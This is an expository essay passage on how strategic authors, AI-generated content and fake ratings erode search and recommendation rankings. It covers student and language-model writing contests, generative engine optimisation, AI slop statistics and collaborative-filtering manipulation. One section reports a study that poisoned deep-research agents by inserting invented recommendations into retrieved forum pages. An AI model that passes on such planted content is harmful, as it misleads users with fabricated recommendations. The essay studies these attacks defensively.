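Raifer and colleagues ran the earliest of these contests in 2017, with students writing the documents. Students who lost a round tended to copy material from the winning document, while winners mostly left their documents alone. Raifer and colleagues also used game theory to show that copying made sense, because the ranking formula was secret and past rankings were the only clue to what would rank well.

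A student who copies the winner can't tell which of its features put it on top, so she may copy the irrelevant ones too. In *Driving the Herd* (2021), Goren, Kurland and colleagues tested how far students would follow a winner that didn't deserve its place. One hundred students in an information retrieval course wrote documents of up to 150 words and competed for bonus marks over 30 queries, in 240 contests of five rounds each. Each contest had two students, who also competed against documents from the 2017 contests that they believed real rivals had written. In most of the contests, the researchers ranked their own document first every round, whatever its score.

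The planted documents had different faults. For the query "barbados", the searcher wanted the island's history. One planted document was a two-sentence note on the island's geology and size, another was about pirates, and a third was a good account of the island that called it "Bimshire" and never used the word "Barbados".

The short documents averaged 30 words, compared with 133 for the examples that students started from. They clearly led students to shorten their own documents sharply over the first four rounds, even though the hidden formula did not particularly reward short documents. In the fifth round the students' documents grew slightly, perhaps because the students had noticed that shortening them didn't help.

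The students also imitated winning documents that lacked the query's words. They removed these words from their own documents despite knowing that search engines look for them. The hidden formula did reward the words, so some of the documents lost rank, and in the last round or two the words began to reappear.

Off-topic winners did the most harm to content. Five people judged each document's relevance, and the number who found the students' documents relevant fell steeply when an off-topic document held first place. In the contests without a planted winner, relevance was about the same after five rounds as at the start, so competition for rank did no visible damage to relevance unless the students had an off-topic winner to imitate.

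Economists call this kind of herding an information cascade. If the first people to act choose badly, later people may treat that choice as evidence, set aside what they know themselves and copy it. The next person then sees even more apparent support for the bad choice.

A flaw in a search engine's ranking formula could have the same effect as planting bad documents, which the engine has no reason to do. Goren and colleagues give the example of an older scoring method that favours short documents. If publishers copied the documents it ranked highest, the whole collection would get shorter. A publisher who got a slanted page to the top could spread the slant in the same way.

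The researchers also changed the formula itself to favour one subtopic, such as the Barbados flag. This moved the students' wording towards that subtopic even more than a planted winner did.

### Language models as authors

Contests between language models can run for many more rounds than contests between students. Mordo and colleagues ran 30-round contests on 30 queries, with small open models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as authors. The authors in each contest used the same model and differed only in their assigned persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor. For comparison, the researchers had data from a seven-round contest among students.

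The models also copied winners, somewhat more than the students did. In games with four authors, the students had 3.8 different documents on average after seven rounds. The models had 3.75 or 3.6, depending on how their instructions presented past rankings. In Gemma's games with five authors, the number of different documents fell to about 2.5 over 30 rounds. Some of this similarity may come from the set-up, because five instances of one model are likely to write alike even if none of them copies another.

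Copying also had benefits. In one version, the researchers told the models not to copy each other, and the documents became more varied. But in most rounds the winners were lower in quality and less relevant than in the version without that instruction. Winning documents were generally more relevant than the others, so models that couldn't imitate them probably lost a way to improve.

In the five-author contests, the quality of the winning documents fell slightly over the 30 rounds. Quality here meant only that human judges considered a document valid rather than spam or keyword-stuffed text. Winning documents written by models received 2.3 to 2.7 votes out of three, compared with about 2.1 for those written by students.

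Mordo and colleagues also varied the ranking formula, using one based on keywords and two based on neural networks, and found that this made very little difference. Changing the author model made the most difference, followed by changing its instructions. A result from one author model may therefore not hold for another.

Search results now mix human and machine writing. In *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025) used contests in which students unknowingly competed against automated authors. They tested rankers on the students' documents, the machine-written documents and both together. On a scale where 100 means always putting the most relevant document first, rankers built on language models scored 92.8 on the students' documents, 91.3 on the machine-written ones and 89.8 on the mixture. Keyword-based rankers showed a similar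 pattern.

The drop on the mixture may simply be due to the number of documents. The mixed lists had five, only two or three of them written by students, and picking the best of five is harder than picking the best of two or three.

### Twenty rounds against a fixed ranker

Unlike these contests, *CHASE*, a simulation by Gao and colleagues, measures ranking decay directly. It covers six domains: retail, video games, books, general web questions, news and debate. Each domain has 20 queries, with 5 to 10 documents per query. The simulation repeats the same steps for 20 rounds.

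1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ranks the documents for each query five times in shuffled order, and the program averages the results.
2. A statistical model compares the top 10 per cent with the rest on 25 features, such as word count, density of citations and similarity to the query. It selects the five features that best separate winners from losers and takes the winners' average on each as the target.
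3. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, rewrites a random selection of the losing documents, about 29 per cent of them, to bring them closer to the target. Its instructions are to keep the facts and invent nothing.
4. Every five rounds, a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The three models come from different companies, which makes it less likely that the judge will favour its own family's writing. Gao and colleagues measured quality-ranking alignment as a rank correlation:

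$$\rho=\text{Spearman}\big(-\lVert \phi(d)-\phi^{*}\rVert,\; Q(d)\big)$$

Here *φ*(*d*) gives document *d*'s values on the five selected features, *φ*\* is the target, and *Q*(*d*) is the judge's average score. A high *ρ* means that documents resembling the winners also tend to be good. The table gives averages over five runs with different random seeds.

| Domain | Alignment, start | Alignment, round 20 | Change | Quality, start | Quality, round 20 |
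|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | −0.047 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | −0.067 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | −0.018 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | −0.107 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | −0.104 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | −0.065 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Alignment fell in all six domains, by an average of 0.068, from 0.12 to 0.05, so resembling a winner became weaker evidence that a document was good. Quality mostly held steady, averaging 2.82 at the start and 2.79 at the end. Books had the largest fall in quality. It also had the smallest fall in alignment, because its alignment was almost zero at the start.

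An alignment of 0.12 is already very weak, so the study shows a poor guide to quality getting worse. It can't show how fast a good guide would decay.

About four fifths of the average fall in alignment came in the first five rounds, and alignment then fluctuated. In news, it climbed back to 0.191 by round 15, above where it had started, before dropping to 0.060. If the simulation had stopped five rounds earlier, alignment would have fallen in only five of the six domains.

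### Was rewriting alone to blame?

Repeated rewriting might weaken alignment regardless of its target. To test this, Gao and colleagues ran a control in which the rewriter aimed at randomly chosen targets, with three seeds in each of three domains.

| Domain | Targets taken from winners | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 (−0.047) | 0.096 → 0.097 (+0.001) |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 (−0.065) | 0.009 → 0.023 (+0.014) |
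| News | 0.164 → 0.060 (−0.104) | 0.221 → 0.185 (−0.036) |

Alignment fell further in every domain when authors aimed for what the winners had in common than when they rewrote at random. Retail is the cleanest comparison, because both versions began at nearly the same level and only the targeted one declined. The debate control began close to zero, so it had little room to fall. In news, random rewriting produced about a third of the decline, which suggests that rewriting did some of the damage by itself.

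Another test, a repeat of the debate simulation, suggests that the measure is noisy. The researchers fixed the chance of rewriting at 30 per cent, almost the same as the usual average. Before any rewriting, alignment was 0.050 instead of 0.104, a difference nearly as large as debate's whole decline in the main runs. Alignment then fell to −0.049, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than its size.

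The judge's scores are a reasonable but imperfect measure of quality. When three people rated 60 of the documents, their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.58.

Quality stayed steady in *CHASE* partly because of its rules. The program rejected any rewrite that changed a document's length by more than half, and a check of 3,472 accepted rewrites found invented material in only 3.4 per cent. Real creators can pad their documents and make things up. *CHASE* tests mostly harmless ways of pursuing a higher rank, and the ranking still became less informative.

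Unlike documents in the copying contests, those in *CHASE* barely became more alike. Their authors adjusted a few features towards an average and never copied a rival's text. A platform that checks only for duplicates could miss this kind of adaptation.

Two simplifications make the results harder to apply elsewhere. The ranker never changed, whereas a real platform could give less weight to features that had stopped indicating quality. The creators in the study also reacted only to the latest winners, without considering what rivals would do or what might work several rounds later. But they received an unusually clear account of what the winners had in common, which real creators would have to piece together from partial and delayed results.

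### Writing for the model that answers

*CHASE* used a language model as its ranker because many search engines now answer questions in prose and link to a few sources. Such an engine typically retrieves candidate pages, reranks them with a second model, and has a language model write an answer from the best few. Generative engine optimisation means changing a page so that these answers cite it more often. The rankings in *CHASE* predicted citation fairly well. When the ranker also wrote answers, it had ranked a cited document above an uncited one about 85 per cent of the time.

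This kind of optimisation is probably harder than early results suggested. Aggarwal and colleagues found in 2024 that adding statistics, quotations and citations to a page could make it substantially more visible in answers. But in studies of this kind, researchers usually give the rewritten page directly to the answering model, whereas a real page has to be retrieved by the search first.

In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete search system with about 171,000 web pages and tested ten rewriting methods on it. They applied each method to a page's main text, to its structural information (the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels) or to both. The table gives the average change relative to the original pages.

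| What the method rewrote | Retrieved in the top 20 | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | −9% | −16% | −6% |
| Structural information | +22% | −17% | +2% |
| Both | +15% | −25% | −5% |

Rewriting the main text, the usual approach in earlier research, made pages less likely to be cited. Some methods replaced everyday words with rarer ones, turning "eating" into "alimentary routines", so the pages no longer matched what people typed. The worst method, based on the learned preferences of answering models, cut citations by 22 per cent.

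The losses at reranking look worse than they are because Kim and colleagues chose test pages that were already in the top ten, so the reranking figure could only stay the same or fall. Rewriting can succeed if it takes every stage into account. Their own method, which does this, raised the share of pages cited from 50 to 58 per cent.

Not all of this is gaming, since the reranker favoured pages that gave the answer early, which also helps readers. In shopping, however, all ten rewriting methods reduced citations. Product pages were often well organised already, and Kim and colleagues suggest that rewriting moved them away from the casual tone of shoppers' questions.

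### Old spam and new manipulation

Stuffing a page with keywords seems to work poorly against these systems. Kim and colleagues had three language models rewrite the same pages. Llama 3.3 often wrote short versions that were heavy on the query's keywords but didn't answer the question. Its version ranked highest of the three in 42 per cent of cases at retrieval, but in only 13 per cent at reranking and 7 per cent in the final answer.

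Some evidence also comes from systems in public use. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, cite another team's measurements, which show that the search stage filters out traditional spam but that text aimed at the answering model still works. In their own experiments, seven kinds of malicious rewriting succeeded about 50 per cent of the time on average against five language models with no special defence. That rate isn't comparable with Kim and colleagues' results, because half of the pages in their study earned a citation before anyone rewrote them.

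Manipulation of this kind is hard to spot because the rewritten page can be entirely accurate and contain no hidden commands. The rewrite adds features that make answering models more likely to use a page as a source, such as figures, references and a confident tone. Good pages have these features too, so a filter that removed pages for having them would remove many of the best sources.

The ranker's biases may add to the problem. Nachimovsky and colleagues cite research showing that rankers built on language models favour text written by language models. They also found that an automated author gained more rank when the ranker used the same model than when it used a different one. If a few models did most of the ranking and most of the writing, pages could gain rank by resembling the ranking model's output, whether or not they contained anything useful to readers.

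### Borrowing the rank of a trusted page

A manipulator doesn't need a high-ranking page of his own if he can add to someone else's. Google's AI answers once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit. The person who posted the joke wasn't trying to influence a search engine, but other people now do this deliberately.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies AI agents that run many searches on a question and then write a long report. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the same discussion threads and videos came up repeatedly, even when users worded their questions differently, so running many searches protects these agents from any one bad source less than it might seem to. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved came from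 sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where members of the public post the content.

The researchers simulated an attack without changing anything on the live web. They intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and added a short passage to one page that recommended something they had invented, such as a Mexican restaurant near Austin. Depending on the agent, 57 to 76 per cent of runs retrieved the altered page. In those runs, the report mentioned the invented item 38 to 51 per cent of the time, so the attack worked in 22 to 37 per cent of all runs.

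When the agents received whole discussion threads instead of short search extracts, the added text made up less than 4 per cent of what they retrieved. The invented item still appeared in 18 to 31 per cent of reports.

The topic made a large difference. Once an agent had retrieved the altered page, it passed on a fake roadside-assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of cases, but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. In a separate test with 460 questions about health supplements, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports. Zhang and colleagues ran that test after moderators of a supplements forum on Reddit reported real attempts at this kind of manipulation.

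The simulation assumed that the added text would stay online long enough for a search engine to index it, although moderators might delete it first. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models may be harder to fool.

The researchers checked only which sources commercial agents cited, because attacking the agents would have meant publishing false recommendations on the real web. Public contributions made up 12 per cent of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 3 of the 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. An agent can use a page without citing it, so these figures may understate how much each agent relies on public contributions.

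### From contests to real markets

The contests probably exaggerate some effects. Students could read every rival's document and see its exact rank, and they lost nothing by copying. They were working for bonus marks and had no readers to lose, whereas a publisher who cut an article to 30 words or changed its subject to pirates might lose subscribers. Most of the contests also concerned a single query. A real page can draw visitors through many different searches, so reshaping it for one may lose visitors from the others.

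The contests are also milder than real competition in other ways. Real creators compete for years and for far more money than a course bonus is worth. They can also buy links or fake engagement, and unlike the rewriter in *CHASE*, they don't have to stay factually accurate.

Whether competition ever settles may depend on how a system shares out attention. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, model publishers who compete for citations in generated answers. Publisher *i* has a payoff of

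$$u_i=r_i-\lambda_i\,d_i$$

where *r*ᵢ is the publisher's share of the citations, *d*ᵢ is how far the published document has moved from what the publisher originally wanted to write, and *λ*ᵢ is the cost of moving it. A document earns citations by being close to the generated answer. But the system writes the answer partly from the publishers' documents, so the answer shifts as they revise.

If the closest document gets all the credit, the game may have no equilibrium in which everyone keeps a fixed document. Publishers can keep outdoing each other and then giving up, like the two creators in *Clickbait vs. Quality* who could not settle on a fixed amount to spend. In simulations, publishers usually settled when credit was shared more gradually, so that a slightly worse document got only slightly less, but only a narrow family of sharing rules guaranteed this.

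In some of the simulations, rules that produced a stable market left users and publishers worse off overall than rules that didn't. *CHASE* ran for twenty rounds, so it can't show whether its authors would eventually have settled, or whether settling would have been an improvement.

Copying the winner is the finding most likely to carry over to real platforms. It appeared among students, among language models and when the two competed, and the troll farms on Facebook did much the same by republishing posts that had already drawn high engagement. The size of the decline in *CHASE* is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on three particular models and a set of features the researchers chose. Measuring decay on a real platform would require independent ratings of the quality of its content before and after creators adapted to the ranking.

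## Mass-produced content and the limits of testing on an audience

In the ranking contests, a high rank became weaker evidence of quality because authors reshaped their documents to suit the ranker. A high rank can also become weaker evidence without any reshaping, if good items become rare among those a platform tests. Most of the items that pass will then be mediocre ones that got lucky, even though the test is as accurate as before.

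Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, argue that free video sites face this problem. Both work in the business, and Zou's team has made short videos for more than ten years. They wrote in October 2026, shortly after the release of Opus 5.5, a language model that people soon used to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. The team used to take five days to make a five-minute science video. Now it can make three to five a day if Zou checks each one, or about twenty a day, a hundred times the old rate, if nobody checks them.

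### A fixed budget of attention

When a platform tries a new video on a small audience, each trial view takes a few seconds of somebody's time and gives the platform a little information about whether the video is good. Suppose that one view yields *c* bits of information on average, that the platform can spare *T* trial views a day, and that creators upload *N* new items. (A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Then

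$$\text{information per item}\le\frac{c\,T}{N}$$

*T* depends on how much time users spend on the platform, so it doesn't grow when creators upload more. If *N* rises a hundredfold, the platform learns a hundredth as much about each item.

A single view gives little information about a video's quality. Suppose 40 per cent of viewers finish a good video, 30 per cent finish a mediocre one, and half of all videos are good. One view then provides about 0.008 bits of information about whether a video is good, so judging it reliably takes well over a hundred views. In this example, the platform passes a video if at least 35 per cent of its trial audience finish it.

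| Trial viewers per video | Good videos that pass | Mediocre videos that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 16% |
| 10 | 62% | 35% |
| 1 | 40% | 30% |

The platform could instead keep the audience at 100 and use more of its users' viewing time for trials. But if untested videos already take up a tenth of that time, a tenfold rise in uploads would leave room for nothing else. The platform can also test more videos by dropping any that the first twenty viewers all swipe away, though this doesn't increase the total viewing time available.

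### A good test with few good items to find

Zou and Xu's simplest example leaves the accuracy of the test alone. A trial passes 90 per cent of good items and 10 per cent of mediocre ones, and only the mix of items changes. By Bayes' formula, the share of passing items that are good is

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the share of good items among those that enter. The table applies this to invented numbers of uploads, with 500 good items in each case.

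| | 5% of entries are good | 0.05% of entries are good |
|---|---|---|
| New items | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Good items that pass | 450 | 450 |
| Mediocre items that pass | 950 | 99,950 |
| Share of passing items that are good | 32% | 0.45% |

The same 450 good items pass in both cases. But the next round of testing might have room for only 1,400 items, the number that passed in the first case. If the platform filled it at random from the items that passed in the second case, only about six of the 450 would get in.

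Mass production also benefits the individual producer. If the videos' results are independent, someone who uploads twenty mediocre videos has an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes, which is close to the 90 per cent chance for a single good video.

Repeated testing repairs much of the damage. Passing a test multiplies the odds that an item is good by nine, because good items are nine times as likely to pass. After three such tests with unrelated errors, 97 per cent of the surviving items are good in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. Rarity alone therefore needn't ruin a platform that tests in stages, but giving every item the same first trial takes a hundred times as many views in the second case as in the first.

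### Three rounds of trials

In Zou and Xu's simulation, 5 per cent of new items are good at the start. An item is shown to 100 viewers, then to 500 if it does well, and then to 2,500. The total number of trial views in each round is fixed, so each item gets fewer viewers as uploads grow.

With up to three times the original volume, nearly everything in the top pool is still good. At ten times the original volume, only about 12 per cent is good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1 per cent.

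These figures assume that all the extra items are mediocre. Zou and Xu's reason is that anyone can now make what they call service-type content, which people watch to meet a need, whereas better tools don't multiply the number of people who have something to say. But the model treats this difference between kinds of content as a difference in quality. A mass-produced explainer that gives a clear answer to a viewer's question has done her some good. If good items multiply as fast as the rest, the top pool at a hundred times the volume is about 10 per cent good, which is still poor, since choosing at random would give 5 per cent.

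In the simulation, the top pool gets worse much sooner if producers design the extra items to pass the trial. Only about 7 per cent of the pool is good when volume triples. Larger trial audiences wouldn't help, because these videos do hold viewers through the opening seconds that the trial measures. This version adds ordinary gaming to the dilution, and the gaming causes most of the harm.

Zou and Xu chose illustrative parameters and did not fit them to any platform's data. When they halved and doubled each parameter in turn, the volume at which good items fell below half of the top pool ranged from three to forty times the original. Doubling three parameters in the platform's favour at once raised that range to between fifty and nearly two hundred times, but users had to spend a fifth of their time on trials. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than the volume at which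 selection breaks down. The hundredfold case is based on the speed of one team working without quality checks, which does not indicate how much a whole platform's uploads will grow.

### Slop in new users' feeds

Kapwing, a video editing platform, has tried to measure how much mass-produced video reaches viewers. For its *AI Slop Report*, researchers opened a new YouTube account in October 2025 and watched the first 500 Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. They classed 104 of them (21 per cent) as AI-generated and 165 as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical video that often but not always comes from AI. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, they repeated the exercise on TikTok in May 2026 and classed 294 of 500 videos (59 per cent) as AI slop.

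Kapwing defines AI slop as careless, low-quality content that people generate automatically to farm views or sway political opinion. But its TikTok count included every video with obviously AI-generated visuals, so a careful history lesson with an AI presenter would have counted as slop. Kapwing also sells video tools and gains publicity from striking figures about video.

Each test used one account, and seven months separated the two, so the higher figure for TikTok could partly reflect growth over time. A new account also sees what is broadly popular until the platform has data on its owner's tastes, which probably matter a great deal. Kapwing checked 10,742 videos under popular TikTok tags and classed 57 per cent of those in the children's category as slop, but only 1.3 per cent of those in fashion.

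A feed could be full of slop because the ranking favours it or because creators upload so much of it. Kapwing acknowledges that it can't tell which was true of YouTube. To find out, researchers would need to know what share of uploads was slop. If that share was also about a fifth, the ranking was neither favouring slop nor filtering it out.

### Uploads to music services

Deezer, a music streaming service based in Paris, publishes figures on uploads of fully AI-generated tracks, which it detects with its own software. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports the figures Deezer gave for January 2026. Deezer published later figures itself, in Deezer (2026) and in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

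| 2026 | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January | 60,000 | 39% |
| April | Almost 75,000 | 44% |
| October | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days |

AI-generated tracks first made up more than half of a day's uploads to Deezer in July, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés*. The January and April figures imply that Deezer received about 95,000 other tracks a day in both months, so AI music was adding to the supply without visibly replacing human work. AI has roughly doubled the number of new tracks, and in Zou and Xu's main simulation, selection still works well at that volume.

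AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8 per cent across its whole catalogue. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks is less than half a per cent of all streams. Many uploaders apparently don't need an audience to like their music, since they collect royalties on plays they arrange themselves. Deezer withholds payment when it detects such plays.

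Spotify's figures are harder to interpret. In September 2025 Spotify announced that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in twelve months, but it did not describe them all as AI-generated. It also didn't give the total number of uploads or the share of streams that were fraudulent, so readers can't work out from the announcement how diluted the catalogue was. In October 2026 Spotify reported that it had also taken 50 million tracks out of its recommendations (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'*), though it had not deleted all of them from the catalogue (Houghton, 2026, *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*).

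### Uploads that nobody hears

The gap between uploads and streams on Deezer suggests that a service can receive a large amount of mass-produced content without many people hearing it. But Deezer automatically keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, and it credits its own measures for their low share of streams. Its figures don't show what would happen on a service that tried every new track on listeners.

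It is also unclear how many platforms give every upload a trial. Zou and Xu base their description of trial rounds on their experience in the industry, not on platforms' documents. X's code limits the number of trial slots for new posts. When uploads multiply under such a system, more posts get no trial, but the remaining trials don't necessarily shrink. Good newcomers suffer whether their trials shrink or they get none. Zou and Xu expect platforms to protect established accounts that already attract advertising and to make entry harder for everyone else. Platforms can use an account's record as evidence without using up new trial views, but newcomers have no record.

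Spotify's update contains some evidence that audiences can still tell slop from other music. Spotify found that the tracks listeners were skipping, ignoring or complaining about were consistently ones it had identified as slop or spam. It did not report how many plays it took to see this pattern, or how much slop listeners played to the end.

### Viewers who like it

Plenty of mass-produced content does well when tested on an audience because people enjoy it. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel on Kapwing's list of AI slop, shows cute pets defeating wild animals. Its 140 videos had about 2 billion views, an average of about 14 million each, which is too many to attribute to luck. MPR News (2025) described an AI-generated video of a kitten, seen more than 2 million times, as funny and "relatably goofy". One critic it quoted objected that the video existed "purely to be engaged with",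 but this is also true of many videos that people make by hand.

Listeners seem to have mixed feelings about AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a poll for Deezer in which 61 per cent of people who stream music said they would listen to a fully AI-generated track at least once out of curiosity, and 41 per cent said they would like to filter such music out. Some may already be listening to it without knowing. Three quarters of those polled thought their playlists contained none, yet nearly 57 per cent of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 had at least one such track in theirs. These are different groups, and one track in a library may mean little. Still, if listeners keep a song and can't tell whether it is AI-generated, its origin is a poor guide to whether they are better off for hearing it.

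Dilution therefore does the most harm where viewers can't easily judge a video's quality. Viewers know whether a kitten video amused them, but they may not know whether a health video is accurate. Kapwing classed a third of the videos under TikTok's health tags as slop.

### Software that reviews items first

The limit on trial views matters less if software can judge an item before anyone sees it. In the example with a million uploads, suppose a program is as accurate as the audience trial and its mistakes are unrelated to the trial's. The program would cut the million to about 100,000 and raise the share of good items from 0.05 to 0.45 per cent. The audience trial would then raise that share to about 4 per cent, using a tenth as many trial views as before.

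Deezer shows that software can work at this scale, at least for the narrow question of whether a track was made by AI. Deezer says it filters out 99.9 per cent of AI music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). At that rate, about 90 of each day's 90,000 AI tracks would get through. Deezer licenses the detector to other companies, so it has a reason to advertise a high figure, and the figure doesn't measure how often the detector wrongly flags human music. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human tracks, it would hide about 900 of them a day. The detector also doesn't assess quality, so it would exclude an excellent AI song and admit a dull human one.

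Zou and Xu say that software can check whether an item meets a minimum standard but can't judge how good it is beyond that. They don't test the second claim, which looks too strong. The language model that judged documents in *CHASE* agreed only moderately with human raters, but its scores were still informative and took up no audience's time. A more serious problem is that a reviewing program gives creators another score to aim at. A producer who can make a hundred versions of a video can keep submitting them until one passes.

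Zou and Xu also object that review software doesn't stop a fixed pot of revenue from being spread across more creators. They cite TikTok's American creator fund, where one well-known creator's pay fell from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined. If falling pay drives good creators away, good items become even rarer.

They propose that software check the basics, that trusted people pick the best of what remains, and that algorithms then spread those picks. The writing site Medium has used a similar system since 2023, with editors nominating stories and staff making the final choice. Zou has a personal interest in the idea, having joined a closed test of a similar scheme on the Chinese platform WeChat as a recommender. An expert's careful viewing may well be as informative as hundreds of casual swipes, but experts have limited time too. If each could judge fifty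 videos a day, the 100,000 left after the software review in the example would require 2,000 experts.

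## Fake accounts and false ratings

A trial audience can separate good items from mediocre ones only if its members are real people giving honest reactions. A creator who doubts that his item will pass the trial can run fake accounts or pay real people for false ratings. He may need very few of either, because a ranking can turn a small early lead into many genuine clicks.

### Two clicks at the edge of a list

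Many news sites list their ten most-read articles. Prawesh and Padmanabhan (2012), in *Analysis of Probabilistic News Recommender Systems*, simulated such a site with 200 articles and 1,500 readers. The tenth and eleventh articles started one click apart. In one version, nine readers in ten picked an article at random from the list, and the rest picked one from outside it.

Under those rules, each listed article gains about 135 clicks by the end, while each unlisted one gains less than one on average. A gap of one click therefore grows to about 135, an effect called count amplification. Someone promoting the eleventh article can reverse the outcome with two false clicks before the first reader arrives. Anyone who waits needs more false clicks, because the tenth article gains about nine clicks from every 100 readers. Ten false clicks are enough only during roughly the first 100 readers, and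 50 only during the first 540 or so.

The jump at the edge of the list causes the problem. Prawesh and Padmanabhan propose choosing the ten articles at random instead, with each article's chance proportional to its clicks. The table compares the two methods when the promoter adds 50 false clicks at the start. The figures are calculated from the simulation's rules, assuming starting counts are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000.

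| | Ten most-clicked articles | Drawn in proportion to clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Eleventh article's chance of a place, before and after | 0% → 100% | about 9% → about 10% |
| Genuine clicks gained through the false ones | about 135 | fewer than 1 |
| Average starting clicks of listed articles | 973 | 667 |

As the last row shows, a random draw often lists articles that readers want less, if clicks indicate what they want. In the simulations, the drawn articles had roughly a third fewer clicks than the true top ten, which Prawesh and Padmanabhan describe as a small loss.

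A site can also use a rule between the proportional draw and the hard cut-off. *A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems* (Prawesh and Padmanabhan, 2021) studies one that makes an article's chance of selection proportional to its clicks raised to a power *γ*. A power of 1 gives the proportional draw, and very high powers approach the hard cut-off. For an article with 950 clicks, 50 false ones improve its odds in a single draw by about 5 per cent at a power of 1 and about 50 per cent at a power of 8. In simulations with 50,000 readers, powers between 2 and 8 amplified small gaps much less than the cut-off did. But any power above 1 still favours articles that are already ahead, so the list can slowly settle on a few of them unless the site keeps adjusting the power.

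Drawing at random removes the jump but doesn't limit a large attack. If the promoter adds 5,000 false clicks instead of 50, the article's chance of a place rises from about 9 to about 45 per cent. A site could also discount clicks that arrive unusually fast, which Prawesh and Padmanabhan tested too. At the reading rate above, a listed article should collect about nine clicks from the first 100 readers. Under their formula, if an article has collected 50 by then, each new click counts as only 0.18 of a click, while an article with ten still gets full credit. The discount worked about as well as random selection against 50 false clicks but could miss an attack with ten.

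Small groups of items can also rise in a ranking without any fake accounts. Germano, Gómez and Le Mens (2019) modelled a page that orders 20 news sources by popularity in *The Few-get-richer*. They found that three left-leaning sources can together attract more clicks than seventeen would. Readers who want a left-leaning source concentrate their clicks on the three, which rise to the top, and readers with no preference then click on whatever is at the top. Someone who directs all his fake accounts to a single item exploits the same effect.

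### Fakes that resemble the user

Personalised systems weight each rating according to who gave it, so an attacker also has to make his accounts look relevant to the people he wants to influence. After somebody manipulated its system, Amazon once recommended a sex manual for gay men to people who had viewed a spiritual guide by a well-known Christian evangelist. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, cite this case and explain why one common method is easy to manipulate.

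The method, called nearest-neighbour, recommended *Forrest Gump* to Peter because similar users had liked it. In the simplest version, similarity is the number of films two people agree on minus the number they disagree on. The table shows a small case of Yan and Van Roy's example, with 1 for liked and 0 for disliked. All honest users have the same taste, but some haven't rated every film.

| Account | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
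|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Honest 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Honest 3 | – | – | 1 | 0 |
| Honest 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Fake 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fake 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fake 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A new user has liked film A and disliked film B, and the system must predict her rating of film C. Honest 1, Fake 1 and Fake 2 are the three accounts that rated C and agree with her on A and B. Their ratings of C are 1, 1 and 0, so the system predicts 0.67. Without the fakes, it would correctly predict 1.

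The attacker could do more damage to this one prediction by registering Fake 2 four times, which would lower it to 0.2. But once the user rated film C, those four accounts would no longer be among her nearest neighbours. The fakes in the table stay effective for longer because each copies an honest user's ratings and adds wrong ones only for films that user hasn't rated. In a longer list of films built the same way, some fakes match the new user perfectly however many films she rates. These fakes spoil the prediction for every second film, and the average error never shrinks.

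### A limit on the distortion

Yan and Van Roy proved that another class of methods, which they call linear, recovers from fake ratings. A method is linear if the model it learns from two data sets combined is the average of the models it learns from each, weighted by size. If a share *r* of accounts is fake, a linear method's model of users' tastes is therefore 1 − *r* parts honest model and *r* parts fake model. As a user rates more films, the method relies more on whichever part better predicts her ratings.

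They define distortion as the average difference between the predictions the method would make from honest data alone and those it makes from all the data:

$$d_n=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(p_k^{\text{honest}}\,\big\|\,p_k^{\text{all}}\big)\Big]\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

Here *n* is the number of items the user has rated, and each *p*ₖ is a set of probabilities for her possible ratings of item *k*. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities match.

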